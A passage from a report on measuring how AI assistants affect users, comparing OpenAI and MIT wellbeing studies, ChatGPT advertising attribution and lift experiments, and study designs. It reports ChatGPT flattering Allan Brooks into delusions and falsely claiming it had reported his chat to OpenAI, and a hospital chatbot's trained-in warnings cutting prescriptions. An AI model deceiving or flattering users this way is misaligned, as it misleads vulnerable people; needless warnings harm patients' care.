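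Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, first analysed more than three million conversations with automated classifiers, which are models that each label a specific feature of a text. Some classifiers checked for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. When one of these detected a theme, others checked for details, such as whether the user sought support or ChatGPT called the user by a pet name. For the study, the system stored the labels but not the conversations.

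Unlike the Claude study, this one linked conversations by the same person. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for up to three months. Most rarely or never showed signs of emotional involvement, but a small group showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional content stayed level or declined for most users and grew for a minority. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives caused the increase.

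They also gave voice users a short survey and received 4,076 responses. About 400 respondents had enough English conversations to compare with their answers. Among these, people who considered ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations with it, so the classifiers were detecting something that users recognised in themselves. But people chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, while the voice mode had started out on phones.

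The trial was the only part that could identify causes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts a person's life.

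The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes, although the conversations differed between conditions. A developer that studied only the records would have seen those differences and might have expected the users to differ too. However, the trial had about 109 people in each of the nine combinations, so it could have missed small effects.

In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long each person had used the chatbot and reported that people with a voice version ended up less lonely and less dependent than people with text. That adjustment is risky because the assigned version affected how much people used ChatGPT. People with the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and people with text for 4.4. Adjusting for something that the assignment changed can bring back the confounding that random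 assignment removed.

In the updated results, people who voluntarily used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes whichever experimental condition they were in, though confounding could explain this. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain why participants were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start.

Only 981 of the 2,539 people who joined the trial finished it. If those who left had reacted differently to ChatGPT from those who stayed, the trial would have missed it. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) notes that both parts of the research also excluded anyone who reported being under 18. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI did not release its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT until the autumn of 2026.

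The trial was far more expensive than an analysis of records. Payments of $100 to each person who finished came to about $98,000, not counting the researchers' time. Based on the findings, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the idea lapsed until reports of severe cases emerged months later. The trial had not tested break reminders, so neither side had an estimate of their effect.

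### Distress among weekly users

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress in conversations with ChatGPT. In a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. The figures were 0.15% for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small detection errors could change the figures substantially.

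ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The percentages therefore correspond to about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, 1.2 million with heightened attachment and 560,000 with possible psychosis or mania. Some people may be in more than one group.

These figures show how many people in distress use ChatGPT, which is a strong reason to care how it replies, but they don't measure how its replies affect people. Many of these people would have been suicidal or delusional without an assistant, some may have become worse because of it, and others may have sought help at its suggestion. A lower rate next year could mean that ChatGPT had become safer, or that people in crisis had stopped confiding in it.

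OpenAI judged its response to the problem by testing its models' outputs. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, the company reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's new pre-release tests check whether a model breaks company policy when a user seems delusional or unhealthily attached to the model. OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult and says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. In *Helping people when they need it most*, the company acknowledged that its safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive situations and needed strengthening in long conversations.

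Li and colleagues, in their paper on the lessons of social media, suggest that companies concentrate on replies because a bad reply is clearly recorded, so an engineer can reproduce it and a manager can assign it to a team. When a user gradually loses confidence in their own judgment, the evidence is less definite, and the assistant may be only one of several causes.

OpenAI also publishes regular statistics on use. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks the longer they have it. Usage could grow this way whether people find ChatGPT useful or can no longer manage without it.

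### When people read the chats

Human reviewers can notice things a classifier wasn't designed to find, but they can read only a tiny fraction of the records. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small group at OpenAI that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

Allan Brooks's case shows how much a developer can miss even when a user tries to tell it. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, who had led safety research at OpenAI, got Brooks's permission to study the transcripts, which total more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag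 ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. OpenAI therefore had software capable of detecting the problem, though this doesn't establish that it was running those tools on the chats at the time.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT told him that it had done so and that staff would review the conversation. ChatGPT cannot report conversations, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Later replies also gave generic advice.

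Brooks was offering an account of how the chats had affected him afterwards, which conversation records usually lack. To collect it, someone would only have had to read his email and pass it on, without running an experiment or intruding on his privacy. Others had written before him. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

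Complaints can't show how common a problem is, and people who continue to believe what the assistant told them won't complain. Complaints can still alert a developer to a kind of harm it had not thought to measure, which it could then look for in its records or test for in a trial.

The table compares the main programmes.

| Programme | What is observed | What is inferred | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
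| Anthropic's Clio, research version | Text of separate conversations | Topics and patterns of use | Links between one person's chats; anything that happened afterwards |
| Disempowerment study (Sharma and colleagues) | Text of separate conversations; thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Risk of distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions | Users' real values and most later actions; a comparison group |
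| OpenAI and MIT, analysis of use (Phang and colleagues) | Labels on voice conversations, linked by user; survey answers | Emotional reliance and how it changes | Events in users' lives; people who ignored the survey; causes |
| OpenAI and MIT, trial (Fang and colleagues) | Questionnaires over 28 days; time spent with ChatGPT | Effects of voice and of conversation topic | A group without a chatbot; the 1,558 people who did not finish; later effects |
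| OpenAI's distress figures | Signs of distress in a week's conversations | Share of users in distress or heavily attached | Whether ChatGPT made them better or worse |
| OpenAI's tests of the April 2025 update | Test scores; reactions of a small group of users | Whether the update was an improvement | Sycophancy; effects on users' beliefs and decisions |
| OpenAI's human review and support | Disturbing chats and users' complaints | Seriousness of individual cases | How common the problem is; people who never complain |
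| Google DeepMind's trials | Beliefs, feelings and actions of recruited participants | Effects of manipulative instructions and of personalisation | People using Gemini for their own purposes |

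## How do advertisers find out whether an advertisement changed behaviour?

Advertisers have long had to work out whether a message caused what someone did later, a problem AI developers now face too. One method, attribution, uses a rule to credit a purchase to an advertisement the customer saw or clicked earlier. The other is an experiment, which withholds the advertisement from some people at random and compares what the two groups buy. Most of the reports advertisers read day to day use attribution, but only an experiment measures the advertisement's causal effect.

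OpenAI now does the first of these for advertisements in ChatGPT and has begun to help advertisers with the second. So it already learns what some users do after they leave a chat, which the studies of conversation records could rarely show.

### From an advertisement to a purchase

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. The advertisements are labelled and appear below the assistant's answers to adults on the Free and Go plans. More than 100,000 advertisers had used them by 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

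Suppose a woman on the free plan asks ChatGPT how to train for a half marathon, then clicks on an advertisement for a running shop below the answer. OpenAI adds an identifier for that click to the address of the page that opens. The shop has installed OpenAI's pixel on its web pages. This short script reads the identifier and stores it for 30 days in a cookie, a small file in her browser (OpenAI, *Measurement Pixel*).

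On Thursday she goes back to the shop's website and buys a pair of shoes for $120. The pixel sends OpenAI a report of the order, with the amount, the time and the stored identifier. The purchase is a conversion, the advertising industry's word for any action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase, a registration, an appointment or a request for a quote. The shop's server can send the same report through a second channel, the Conversions API, which still works when a browser blocks the script. If both reports have the same event number, OpenAI counts the order once.

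OpenAI then tries to match the order to a click. The identifier makes this easy, unless she clicked on her phone and bought on her laptop, which has no cookie. In that case, the pixel can send a scrambled version of the email address she typed at the checkout. The same address always produces the same 64 characters, so OpenAI can look for a match without receiving the address itself. Since August 2026, the pixel has collected such details from website forms by default. Where no match is possible, OpenAI may use patterns in other purchases to estimate how many of the remaining orders to credit to advertisements, according to OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement*. The trade publication PPC Land notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much of a reported total might be estimated.

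Finally, OpenAI checks the attribution window, the period after a click in which a purchase can count. Advertisers can set it to 7, 14 or 30 days. The Thursday purchase falls within all three, so one conversion appears in the shop's report, usually within a day or two.

If she had only looked at the advertisement and bought the shoes on Tuesday morning, no click would connect her to the sale. In August 2026 OpenAI added a measure for such cases called a view-through conversion, which is a purchase within one day of seeing an advertisement when no click qualifies for the credit. At first OpenAI left these purchases out of the main total. Its documents now contradict each other. According to OpenAI's *Measure Results*, the total includes them if the advertiser turns on the one-day window, but according to the developer documentation, it doesn't. The same purchases could therefore make a campaign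 look more or less successful, depending on which document is right.

### Three advertisements and one pair of shoes

Most customers see more than one advertisement. Suppose the runner clicks on the one in ChatGPT on Monday and another beside her search results on Wednesday. At noon on Thursday, she sees a third before a video but doesn't click on it. She buys the shoes that evening.

A last-click rule credits the whole sale to the search advertisement. A rule based on the latest advertisement seen within a day, clicked or not, credits it to the video. Multi-touch rules divide the credit. One common version gives every advertisement on the path an equal share, and another gives 40% each to the first and last and 20% to those in between.

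| Rule | ChatGPT, clicked Monday | Search, clicked Wednesday | Video, seen Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last click | $0 | $120 | $0 |
| Latest view within a day | $0 | $0 | $120 |
| Multi-touch, equal shares | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Multi-touch, weighted to first and last | $48 | $24 | $48 |
| Each company's own report | $120 | $120 | $120 |

The last row shows what the shop may find if it adds up the three companies' reports. OpenAI applies a last-touch rule to its own advertisements and doesn't see the ones on the search engine or the video site. All three companies can claim the same sale without breaking their own rules. Outside firms sell software that collects the whole path and removes the double counting. This corrects the total, but how credit for a sale is divided is still a convention.

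None of these rules accounts for whether she would have bought the shoes anyway. She was training for a race and needed shoes, and she may have used the shop for years. Attribution can also give an advertisement too little credit. If she had noticed the shop's name in ChatGPT and walked into its branch a month later, no rule in the table would have credited ChatGPT.

Targeting makes the overcounting worse. OpenAI chooses advertisements by expected relevance and outcomes, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*, and advertisers can have the system optimise for conversions. Many of the people most likely to produce a credited conversion were about to buy anyway. A system that learns from credited purchases can therefore get better at finding people who would have bought without the advertisement, and its reported results will improve as it does.

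### Comparing people who could have seen it

The experimental alternative is to use a random holdout group. The extra conversions in the group that could receive the advertisement are the lift.

Suppose the running shop puts 500,000 ChatGPT users in an advertising group and another 500,000 in a holdout group. In each group, 200,000 people have a conversation about running in which the advertisement would appear. Of these people, 2,400 in the advertising group buy shoes, compared with 2,000 in the holdout group. The advertisement caused about 400 purchases, a lift of 20% (400 divided by 2,000).

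The shop would have reached very different answers without the holdout group. Suppose 1,500 of the 300,000 people in the advertising group who never saw the advertisement bought shoes. That is 0.5%, compared with 1.2% of those who saw it, so the advertisement would seem to have raised purchases by 140%. Most of that difference is because people who talk about running buy more running shoes.

Attribution would mislead the shop about whether the campaign made money. Suppose the campaign cost $20,000 and the reports credited it with 1,600 sales, at $12.50 each. If the shop earns $40 on a pair before advertising costs, the campaign looks very profitable. But the experiment found only 400 extra sales, at $50 each, so the shop lost $10 on each. Because of chance, that 400 has a margin of error of about 130 in either direction, which puts the cost of each extra sale between $38 and $74. The shop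 probably lost money, and it can be sure that each extra sale cost more than $12.50.

This calculation depends on knowing which people in the holdout group would have seen the advertisement. The shop could instead compare all 500,000 people in each group, but the advertisement could not have affected 300,000 people in each group, and their purchases would add random variation. The estimate would still be about 400 extra purchases, with a margin of error of about 170.

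An older solution was to show the holdout group a charity's advertisement in the same slots, then compare the people who saw it with those who saw the advertiser's own. Somebody has to pay for the charity's slots. Worse, modern systems show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it, and people who respond to a charity may be quite unlike those who respond to a shoe shop. The people who saw each advertisement are then not comparable, even though they were assigned to their groups at random.

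Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017) solved this in *Ghost Ads*. When the system is about to show the shop's advertisement to someone in the holdout group, it logs a "ghost ad" and shows whichever advertisement was next in line. The shop can then compare people who saw its advertisement with people who would have seen it, and nobody has to buy slots for a charity. The holdout group also sees what it would have seen if the shop had not advertised, usually a rival's advertisement, which is the alternative the shop cares about.

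In a variant for large advertising networks, the system predicts for people in both groups whether the advertisement would win the slot, and the analyst compares everyone with a positive prediction. This avoids the problem that seeing the first advertisement can change what a person does next and therefore which advertisements they get later. Johnson and colleagues tried it on a campaign that showed advertisements across the web to an online retailer's past visitors. The advertisements raised visits to the retailer's site by 17.2% and purchases by 10.5%. An attribution report would overcount people who have already visited a shop, so it matters that a proper comparison still found an effect among them.

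### Regional experiments and surveys

A company can also randomise places instead of people, advertising in some cities but not others and comparing the change in sales. If weekly sales rise from 10,000 to 10,800 in the cities with advertising and from 10,000 to 10,300 in the rest, the campaign accounts for about 500 of the 800 extra weekly sales, and the other 300 would have happened anyway.

This method needs only sales totals by region, which can include purchases in physical shops, and doesn't require cookies, email addresses or click identifiers. Its estimates are less precise, though, because a country has millions of people but perhaps a couple of hundred usable regions, and a marathon or a snowstorm in one region can shift its sales by more than the advertising does. Some customers also live in one region and shop in another.

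When purchases are too rare or too slow to measure, as with cars, advertisers use brand-lift surveys. They ask a sample from the advertising group and a sample from the holdout group a question such as "Which of these running shops have you heard of?" If 34% of 2,000 people in the first sample name the advertised shop, and 30% of 2,000 in the second do, the lift is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

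These surveys measure what people remember or believe, which can be a poor guide to what they do, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with petitions. But with random assignment and enough answers, an advertising company can use a brand-lift survey to estimate a causal effect on belief from a single question. The next section discusses the harder problem of whether a developer could ask its users more serious questions in the same way.

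### How wrong attribution can be

The best-known demonstration comes from experiments at eBay, which was spending heavily on advertisements beside search results (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015, *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*).

eBay's experiments began in 2012 with searches that included the word "eBay". The company stopped paying for advertisements on these searches at Yahoo and Microsoft but continued at Google, which served as the comparison. Of the paid clicks that eBay gave up, 99.5% came back through the free search results just below. People who typed the company's name were already looking for its website, so eBay had been paying for visits that it would almost all have received anyway. An attribution report would have counted every one of those paid clicks that ended in a purchase as a success.

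Advertising on searches for products, such as a guitar or a pair of shoes, seemed a better use of the money, because the person might otherwise go elsewhere. To test this, eBay switched off its Google advertisements for about two months in roughly 30% of American regions, chosen at random. Sales there fell by less than 1%, a change that chance could explain. The researchers estimated that eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent, with a margin of error from 3 cents to more than the whole dollar. A simple comparison of spending and sales across regions and days, using the company's ordinary data, implied a return of more than 4,100%, because eBay spent most when and where people were already shopping.

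Despite the average result, the advertisements did bring in new customers and people who seldom used eBay. But most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, whose purchases didn't change. A small shop that few people have heard of might get a good return from the same kind of advertisement, so the result can't be generalised to all search advertising. It does show that a large company with plenty of data could be wrong about the value of its own advertising for years.

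Even with better statistics than eBay's simple comparison, advertisers often can't remove the confounding without an experiment. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, using 15 American advertising trials on Facebook with 500 million observations of users. Because each trial had a holdout group, they knew the advertisement's true effect to within a margin of error. They then tried to estimate that effect without the holdout group, by comparing people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't and adjusting for age, sex, past behaviour and much else. In half the trials, every method they tried was wrong by a factor of three or more.

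Fifteen trials might have been an unrepresentative sample, and the statistical methods have since improved. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) repeated the exercise with 663 Facebook trials and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, far more than an ordinary advertiser has. One method compared people who had a similar predicted chance of seeing the advertisement. The other, double machine learning, predicted both who would see the advertisement and who would buy, then looked for a link between the errors in the two predictions. The table shows the median lift from the trials and from each method, for outcomes ranging from early steps, such as viewing a web page, to late ones, such as buying.

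| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching on chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For late steps, the better of the two methods gave a median estimate almost five times too large. Facebook had chosen who saw each advertisement partly by predicting who would respond, using signals that changed from moment to moment, and even 5,000 facts about a person did not capture everything behind that choice. Facebook employees were among the researchers on both studies, which gave the teams access to data that outsiders could not obtain. The results reflect poorly on the kind of measurement used to sell much online advertising.

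Experiments can also miss real effects, because the effects of advertising are small and purchases vary a great deal. If the running shop's advertisement had the 5% lift that was typical of purchases on Facebook, it would have caused 100 extra sales among the 200,000 people who saw it, with a margin of error of about 125. A trial with 400,000 relevant people could therefore have missed the effect. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports the same problem in 25 large field experiments. In half of them, the range of uncertainty about the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser often could not tell a campaign that lost a lot of money from a very profitable one. A company that needs an answer every week will be tempted to go back to attribution, because it always produces a number.

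### What ChatGPT's advertisers know so far

OpenAI's advertising started without conversion measurement. The company added the pixel and the Conversions API in May 2026, and view-through reporting in August. It announced further tools on 5 October in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (OpenAI, 2026). Three outside firms, Haus, Measured and WorkMagic, will explore regional experiments with OpenAI. The stated purpose is to help advertisers understand the causal effect of their ChatGPT advertisements (Sina Finance, 2026).

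*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news summary, lists three results published that day that show why the method matters. Weight Watchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer credited to ChatGPT than its average for those credited to paid search. Of the visitors whom ChatGPT advertisements sent to Portland Leather, 93% were new to the shop. WorkMagic found a statistically significant lift in sales for Dose, a wellness brand, and 67% of the extra purchases came from new customers.

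The Weight Watchers figure compares two costs that both rest on attribution. *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says* (Rijo, 2026) notes that DoubleVerify, the measurement firm that supplied the figure, gave no spending, dates or number of conversions. Even with those details, the figure would show only that ChatGPT earned credit for conversions at a lower cost than search advertising, and eBay's experience suggests that credit for search advertising can be worth very little. The Portland Leather figure is somewhat more encouraging because new visitors were less likely to have bought anyway, if eBay's customers are a guide, though not every visit leads to a purchase. Only the Dose result is presented as separating the sales that the advertising caused from the rest. WorkMagic sells such measurements and OpenAI chose which results to publish, so one success is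 weak evidence about the typical campaign.

Some advertisers draw the same distinction. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions* that the owner of BestMoney, a website that compares financial products, gets just over 1% of its finance conversions from ChatGPT advertisements. BestMoney's marketing chief, Hila Gil-Dotan, wants to judge the sales that AI influences by "lift, not last click", because the platforms don't report many of those sales.

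Advertisers see totals for how often an advertisement appeared, how many people clicked, what it cost and how many conversions it led to, broken down by device, country and platform. OpenAI does not give them users' chats, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations or IP addresses. The shop knows who bought its shoes. It can have OpenAI add the campaign and advertisement numbers to the address of the page that opens, so it can tell which advertisement brought in a particular order.

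Unlike the advertiser, OpenAI has both the conversation and the shop's report of the purchase. According to its developer documentation, it does not currently use pixel data to personalise anything for individual users. But the reports contain the kind of evidence that Sharma and colleagues mostly lacked, because a shop's website reports every order automatically if the customer's browser and privacy choices allow it.

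### Advertisements are measured, answers are not

OpenAI says in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) that better measurement will help it build ad-selection systems "accountable to real outcomes rather than impressions alone". Suppose the runner had ignored the advertisement, but ChatGPT's answer had recommended a particular shoe and she had bought it the next day. The answer would have influenced her at least as directly, but because there was no advertisement to credit, no report would have shown the purchase as something ChatGPT had affected.

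A perfect lift test would not detect that influence either. OpenAI keeps its advertisements separate from its answers, so people in the advertising group and the holdout group receive the same kind of answers. Any effect of those answers occurs in both groups and cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's results from the other's. OpenAI would have to vary the answers to measure their effect.

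The measurements also leave out many of the people and conversations that matter most for harm. OpenAI does not place advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, and it doesn't show them to subscribers on its more expensive plans or to anyone it identifies as under 18. These limits are sensible, but they mean that the pixel has nothing to match when a distressed user acts on what ChatGPT told them. The pixel would also miss the claims handler's resignation, even if her chats had carried advertisements, because employers don't use pixels to record resignations.

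## Could advertising's methods show what an assistant does to its users?

A developer could measure an assistant's influence with the experiments advertisers use, because it can randomly choose which version each user gets. Measuring the outcome would be harder. A shop's website records every order automatically, but the developer would usually have to ask users what they believe. With about 1,100 answers from each group, it could detect an average change of three points on a 100-point scale. Severe harm to one user in a thousand would hardly move that average, so the developer would have to look for individual cases.

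### Exposure, conversion, window and control group

An advertisement is a fixed message that appears at a recorded time, and a conversation contains nothing comparable. The claims handler read dozens of replies over six weeks. Her own questions prompted all of them, and nobody else received the same ones. Li and colleagues add that a user's next question may partly reflect the assistant's previous answer. Crediting her resignation to the last reply before it would be at least as arbitrary as last-click attribution. It makes more sense to treat the version of the assistant, or one of its features, as the exposure.

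The logic of ghost ads still applies. If a developer withholds memory from a random group, many users may never have a chat in which an old memory would make a difference, and including them adds noise. The system could record the first time a memory would alter a reply to a user in either group, and the developer could compare only those users from then on. The developer shouldn't select users by later occasions, because by then memory may have affected what one group discusses.

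Beliefs leave no equivalent of a purchase record. A developer might try to infer them from the chats, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that models that estimate psychological traits from text are only weak approximations, and that people may not mention what they feel. Text and surveys can also lead to different conclusions. In the personalisation trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose assistant remembered earlier chats did not report confiding in it more than people without personalisation did. But in an exploratory count, the number of personal details in their messages rose faster from day to day than in the other group's.

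The attribution window has no obvious counterpart either. Most of the political persuasion in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues had faded after ten months, but other effects may take time to appear. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. These users felt no more competent or independent than a comparison group when the two weeks ended, but felt more so two weeks later. A developer should therefore survey people several times and fix the dates in advance, so that it can't choose the date that gives the result it prefers.

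A control group for an assistant is also harder to keep separate. Someone in an advertising holdout group sees a different advertisement, but someone who loses access to ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini. The experiment would then measure ChatGPT's effect relative to its rivals, which helps in judging OpenAI but doesn't show how assistants in general affect people. Zhao and colleagues prevented such switching by blocking more than thirty AI services in participants' browsers, which a developer can't do to its customers.

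Users also choose what to discuss and whether to discuss it with an AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they wanted to talk about an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Participants rated the AI's support above a person's only if they had asked for the AI. Talking to the AI made participants more willing to choose an AI in future, whichever they had asked for.

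Shi and colleagues also examined the daily conversations in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Participants' preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal. A trial that assigned everyone a neutral topic would have missed this change, and so would a questionnaire that didn't ask whom people wanted to talk to.

Because users choose what to discuss, a new version of an assistant may draw more people into personal conversations. Comparing only the users who had such conversations can then reintroduce confounding, as adjusting for time spent can. The developer has to compare everyone assigned to each version, or everyone who reached the same point before the versions could have affected them.

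### Designs that could work

Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of studying people's long-term use of AI. Controlled trials can isolate causes, but they usually last only weeks, participants drop out, and people may behave differently when they know they are being observed. Field studies cover ordinary use by many kinds of people, but they can't establish causes, and companies hold most of the data. Simulated users let researchers study dangerous situations without exposing anyone to them, but the simulations become less realistic as they get longer and can't reveal risks absent from the model's training data.

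A developer can also randomly assign versions of its product to people who already use it for their own purposes. This combines the main strength of a trial with the main strength of a field study. The table lists this design and the alternatives.

| Design | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to model versions, with surveys before and after | Difference between the versions, for the people who use them | No estimate of the effect of assistants as a whole |
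| Holdout group for one feature | Effect of that feature | The groups may differ in more than the feature |
| Encouragement: a random offer of access | Effect on people who use the assistant because of the offer | Few may accept, which makes the estimate imprecise |
| Staggered regional launch | Effect of access in the regions that get it first | Few regions, and local events can distort the comparison |
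| Deactivation: paying a random group to stop | Effect of giving up assistants, for people willing to do so | Keen users refuse to take part |
| Opt-in panel that links chats to surveys | Patterns among volunteers, and changes if it follows the same people | No causes, unless the developer also randomises |
| Simulated users | How the assistant behaves over a long series of chats | No person whose beliefs could change |

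Random assignment to versions would be the easiest method to add for a developer that already runs A/B tests, as OpenAI does. Surveying users of both versions before and after the test would make it a form of outcome monitoring. It would estimate the effect of an update, which is the part of an assistant's influence that the developer can most easily change.

A holdout group for a single feature works in the same way, provided the feature is the only difference between the groups, which can be hard to ensure. After the first session of the personalisation trial, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the AI's advice than people in the group without personalisation, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the gap came from the instructions on how to personalise, which only those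 two versions had. A developer that switched memory and its instructions on and off together could confuse their effects.

#### Encouragement

A developer that can't or shouldn't withhold a product from anyone can still encourage a random group to use it and compare that whole group with everyone else. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this type at a large public hospital in China. For a month, the researchers offered a random half of certain doctors' patients free access to a chatbot before their appointments. The experiment covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits, and only 17% of those offered access used the chatbot.

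The outcomes came from hospital records rather than patients' own reports. Of patients without the offer, 87% received a prescription, and the offer reduced that share by 4.6 percentage points. It also raised the share of visits with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. If the offer affected only patients who used the chatbot, the 17% who used it must account for the whole change. Dividing each effect by 0.17 gives a 27-point reduction in prescriptions and a 16-point increase in testing among users. These estimates apply to people who accept such an offer. Patients who would use a chatbot only if their doctor insisted might respond differently.

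The hospital experiment is also a good argument for measuring outcomes. The chatbot attached warnings to about 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, while 94.5% of its mentions of diagnostic tests were recommendations without any warning. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to the caution that developers train into their models, partly to limit legal liability. A reviewer checking the replies one by one would probably have approved of the caution, without being able to learn that it changed what doctors prescribed. The researchers don't claim to know whether the change was good for patients.

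#### Staggered launches

If a company launches a feature in some countries before others, the countries that get it later can serve as a control group. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) measured how much petitions changed in the three early countries, then subtracted the change in Australia over the same weeks, a method called difference-in-differences. The method assumes that without the tool, petitions in all four countries would have followed the same trend, as they had before the launch.

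The tool made the median petition about 54 words longer, an increase of roughly half, and people who rated a sample of petitions judged those written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive. Output testing alone would have favoured the tool, but the petitions did no better. The share that received a comment within thirty days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3.

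A government can create a similar comparison by accident. OpenAI disabled access to ChatGPT in Italy when the country banned it in March 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares the work of Italian programmers before, during and after the ban with that of programmers in France and Portugal.

Estimates of a product's effect based on its launch can mislead when there is no region without the product for comparison. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) looks for a change in Reddit's question-and-answer communities after ChatGPT appeared. It repeats the same calculation for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT did not exist and so could have had no effect. The estimates for ChatGPT's launch were no larger than those for the earlier dates, because the communities had been changing gradually for years. Any developer that compares users before and after an update should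 run the same check on earlier dates.

#### Panels and simulations

Anthropic already links some users' chats to their survey answers. In April 2026 it launched a monthly survey about work, which invites a random sample of Claude users. It then used its privacy-preserving system to match about 9,700 respondents to samples of their sessions (Anthropic, 2026). The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Anthropic can't tell from the survey whether delegating made them optimistic or optimists delegate more, partly because it invites new people each month and so doesn't observe the same person before and after.

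A panel that followed the same volunteers over time could measure changes in their beliefs and behaviour. If the developer also randomly assigned them to different versions of the assistant, it could identify what caused those changes, and the linked chats might help explain how. The volunteers would still be unusual, because few people agree to hand over their conversations.

Simulated users can't replace experiments with real users, but they are useful when an experiment would be dangerous. For *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), Min, Chandra and colleagues built simulated users from the chat histories of 22 volunteers and ran 14,256 simulations, each of 60 sessions with an assistant that had memory. Halfway through most simulations, the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. The assistant rarely gave plainly bad advice afterwards, but it often recommended next steps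 too early and left out follow-up that clinicians expected.

Reviewers found that the simulated messages matched each person's profile about as well as that person's real messages did. This doesn't show that a simulated user would change their mind when the real person would, so the simulations test the assistant but not its effect on people. They are a demanding form of what this report calls output testing. A developer could use them to decide which behaviours to study in real users.

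### What could distort the results

#### Heavy use

Comparing a developer's heaviest users with everyone else is not a reliable substitute for the experiment, because heavy users may differ from the rest in other ways that affect the outcome. The same confounding made comparisons based on voluntary use unreliable in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

Time spent may not even identify the people whom an assistant affects most. In the deactivation trial, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the reduction was unrelated to how many minutes a day they used it. People chose when to open their accounts, so long-standing users may differ from newer ones in other ways. Still, a developer that surveyed only the heaviest daily users could miss the people most affected.

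#### People who don't answer

Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to two versions of an assistant, and the new version harms 2% of its users while the old one harms 1%. If 20% of unharmed users answer a survey but only 10% of harmed users do, about 1% of respondents with the new version will report harm, compared with 0.5% of respondents with the old one. The difference in the survey results will be about half the true difference, even though users were assigned at random.

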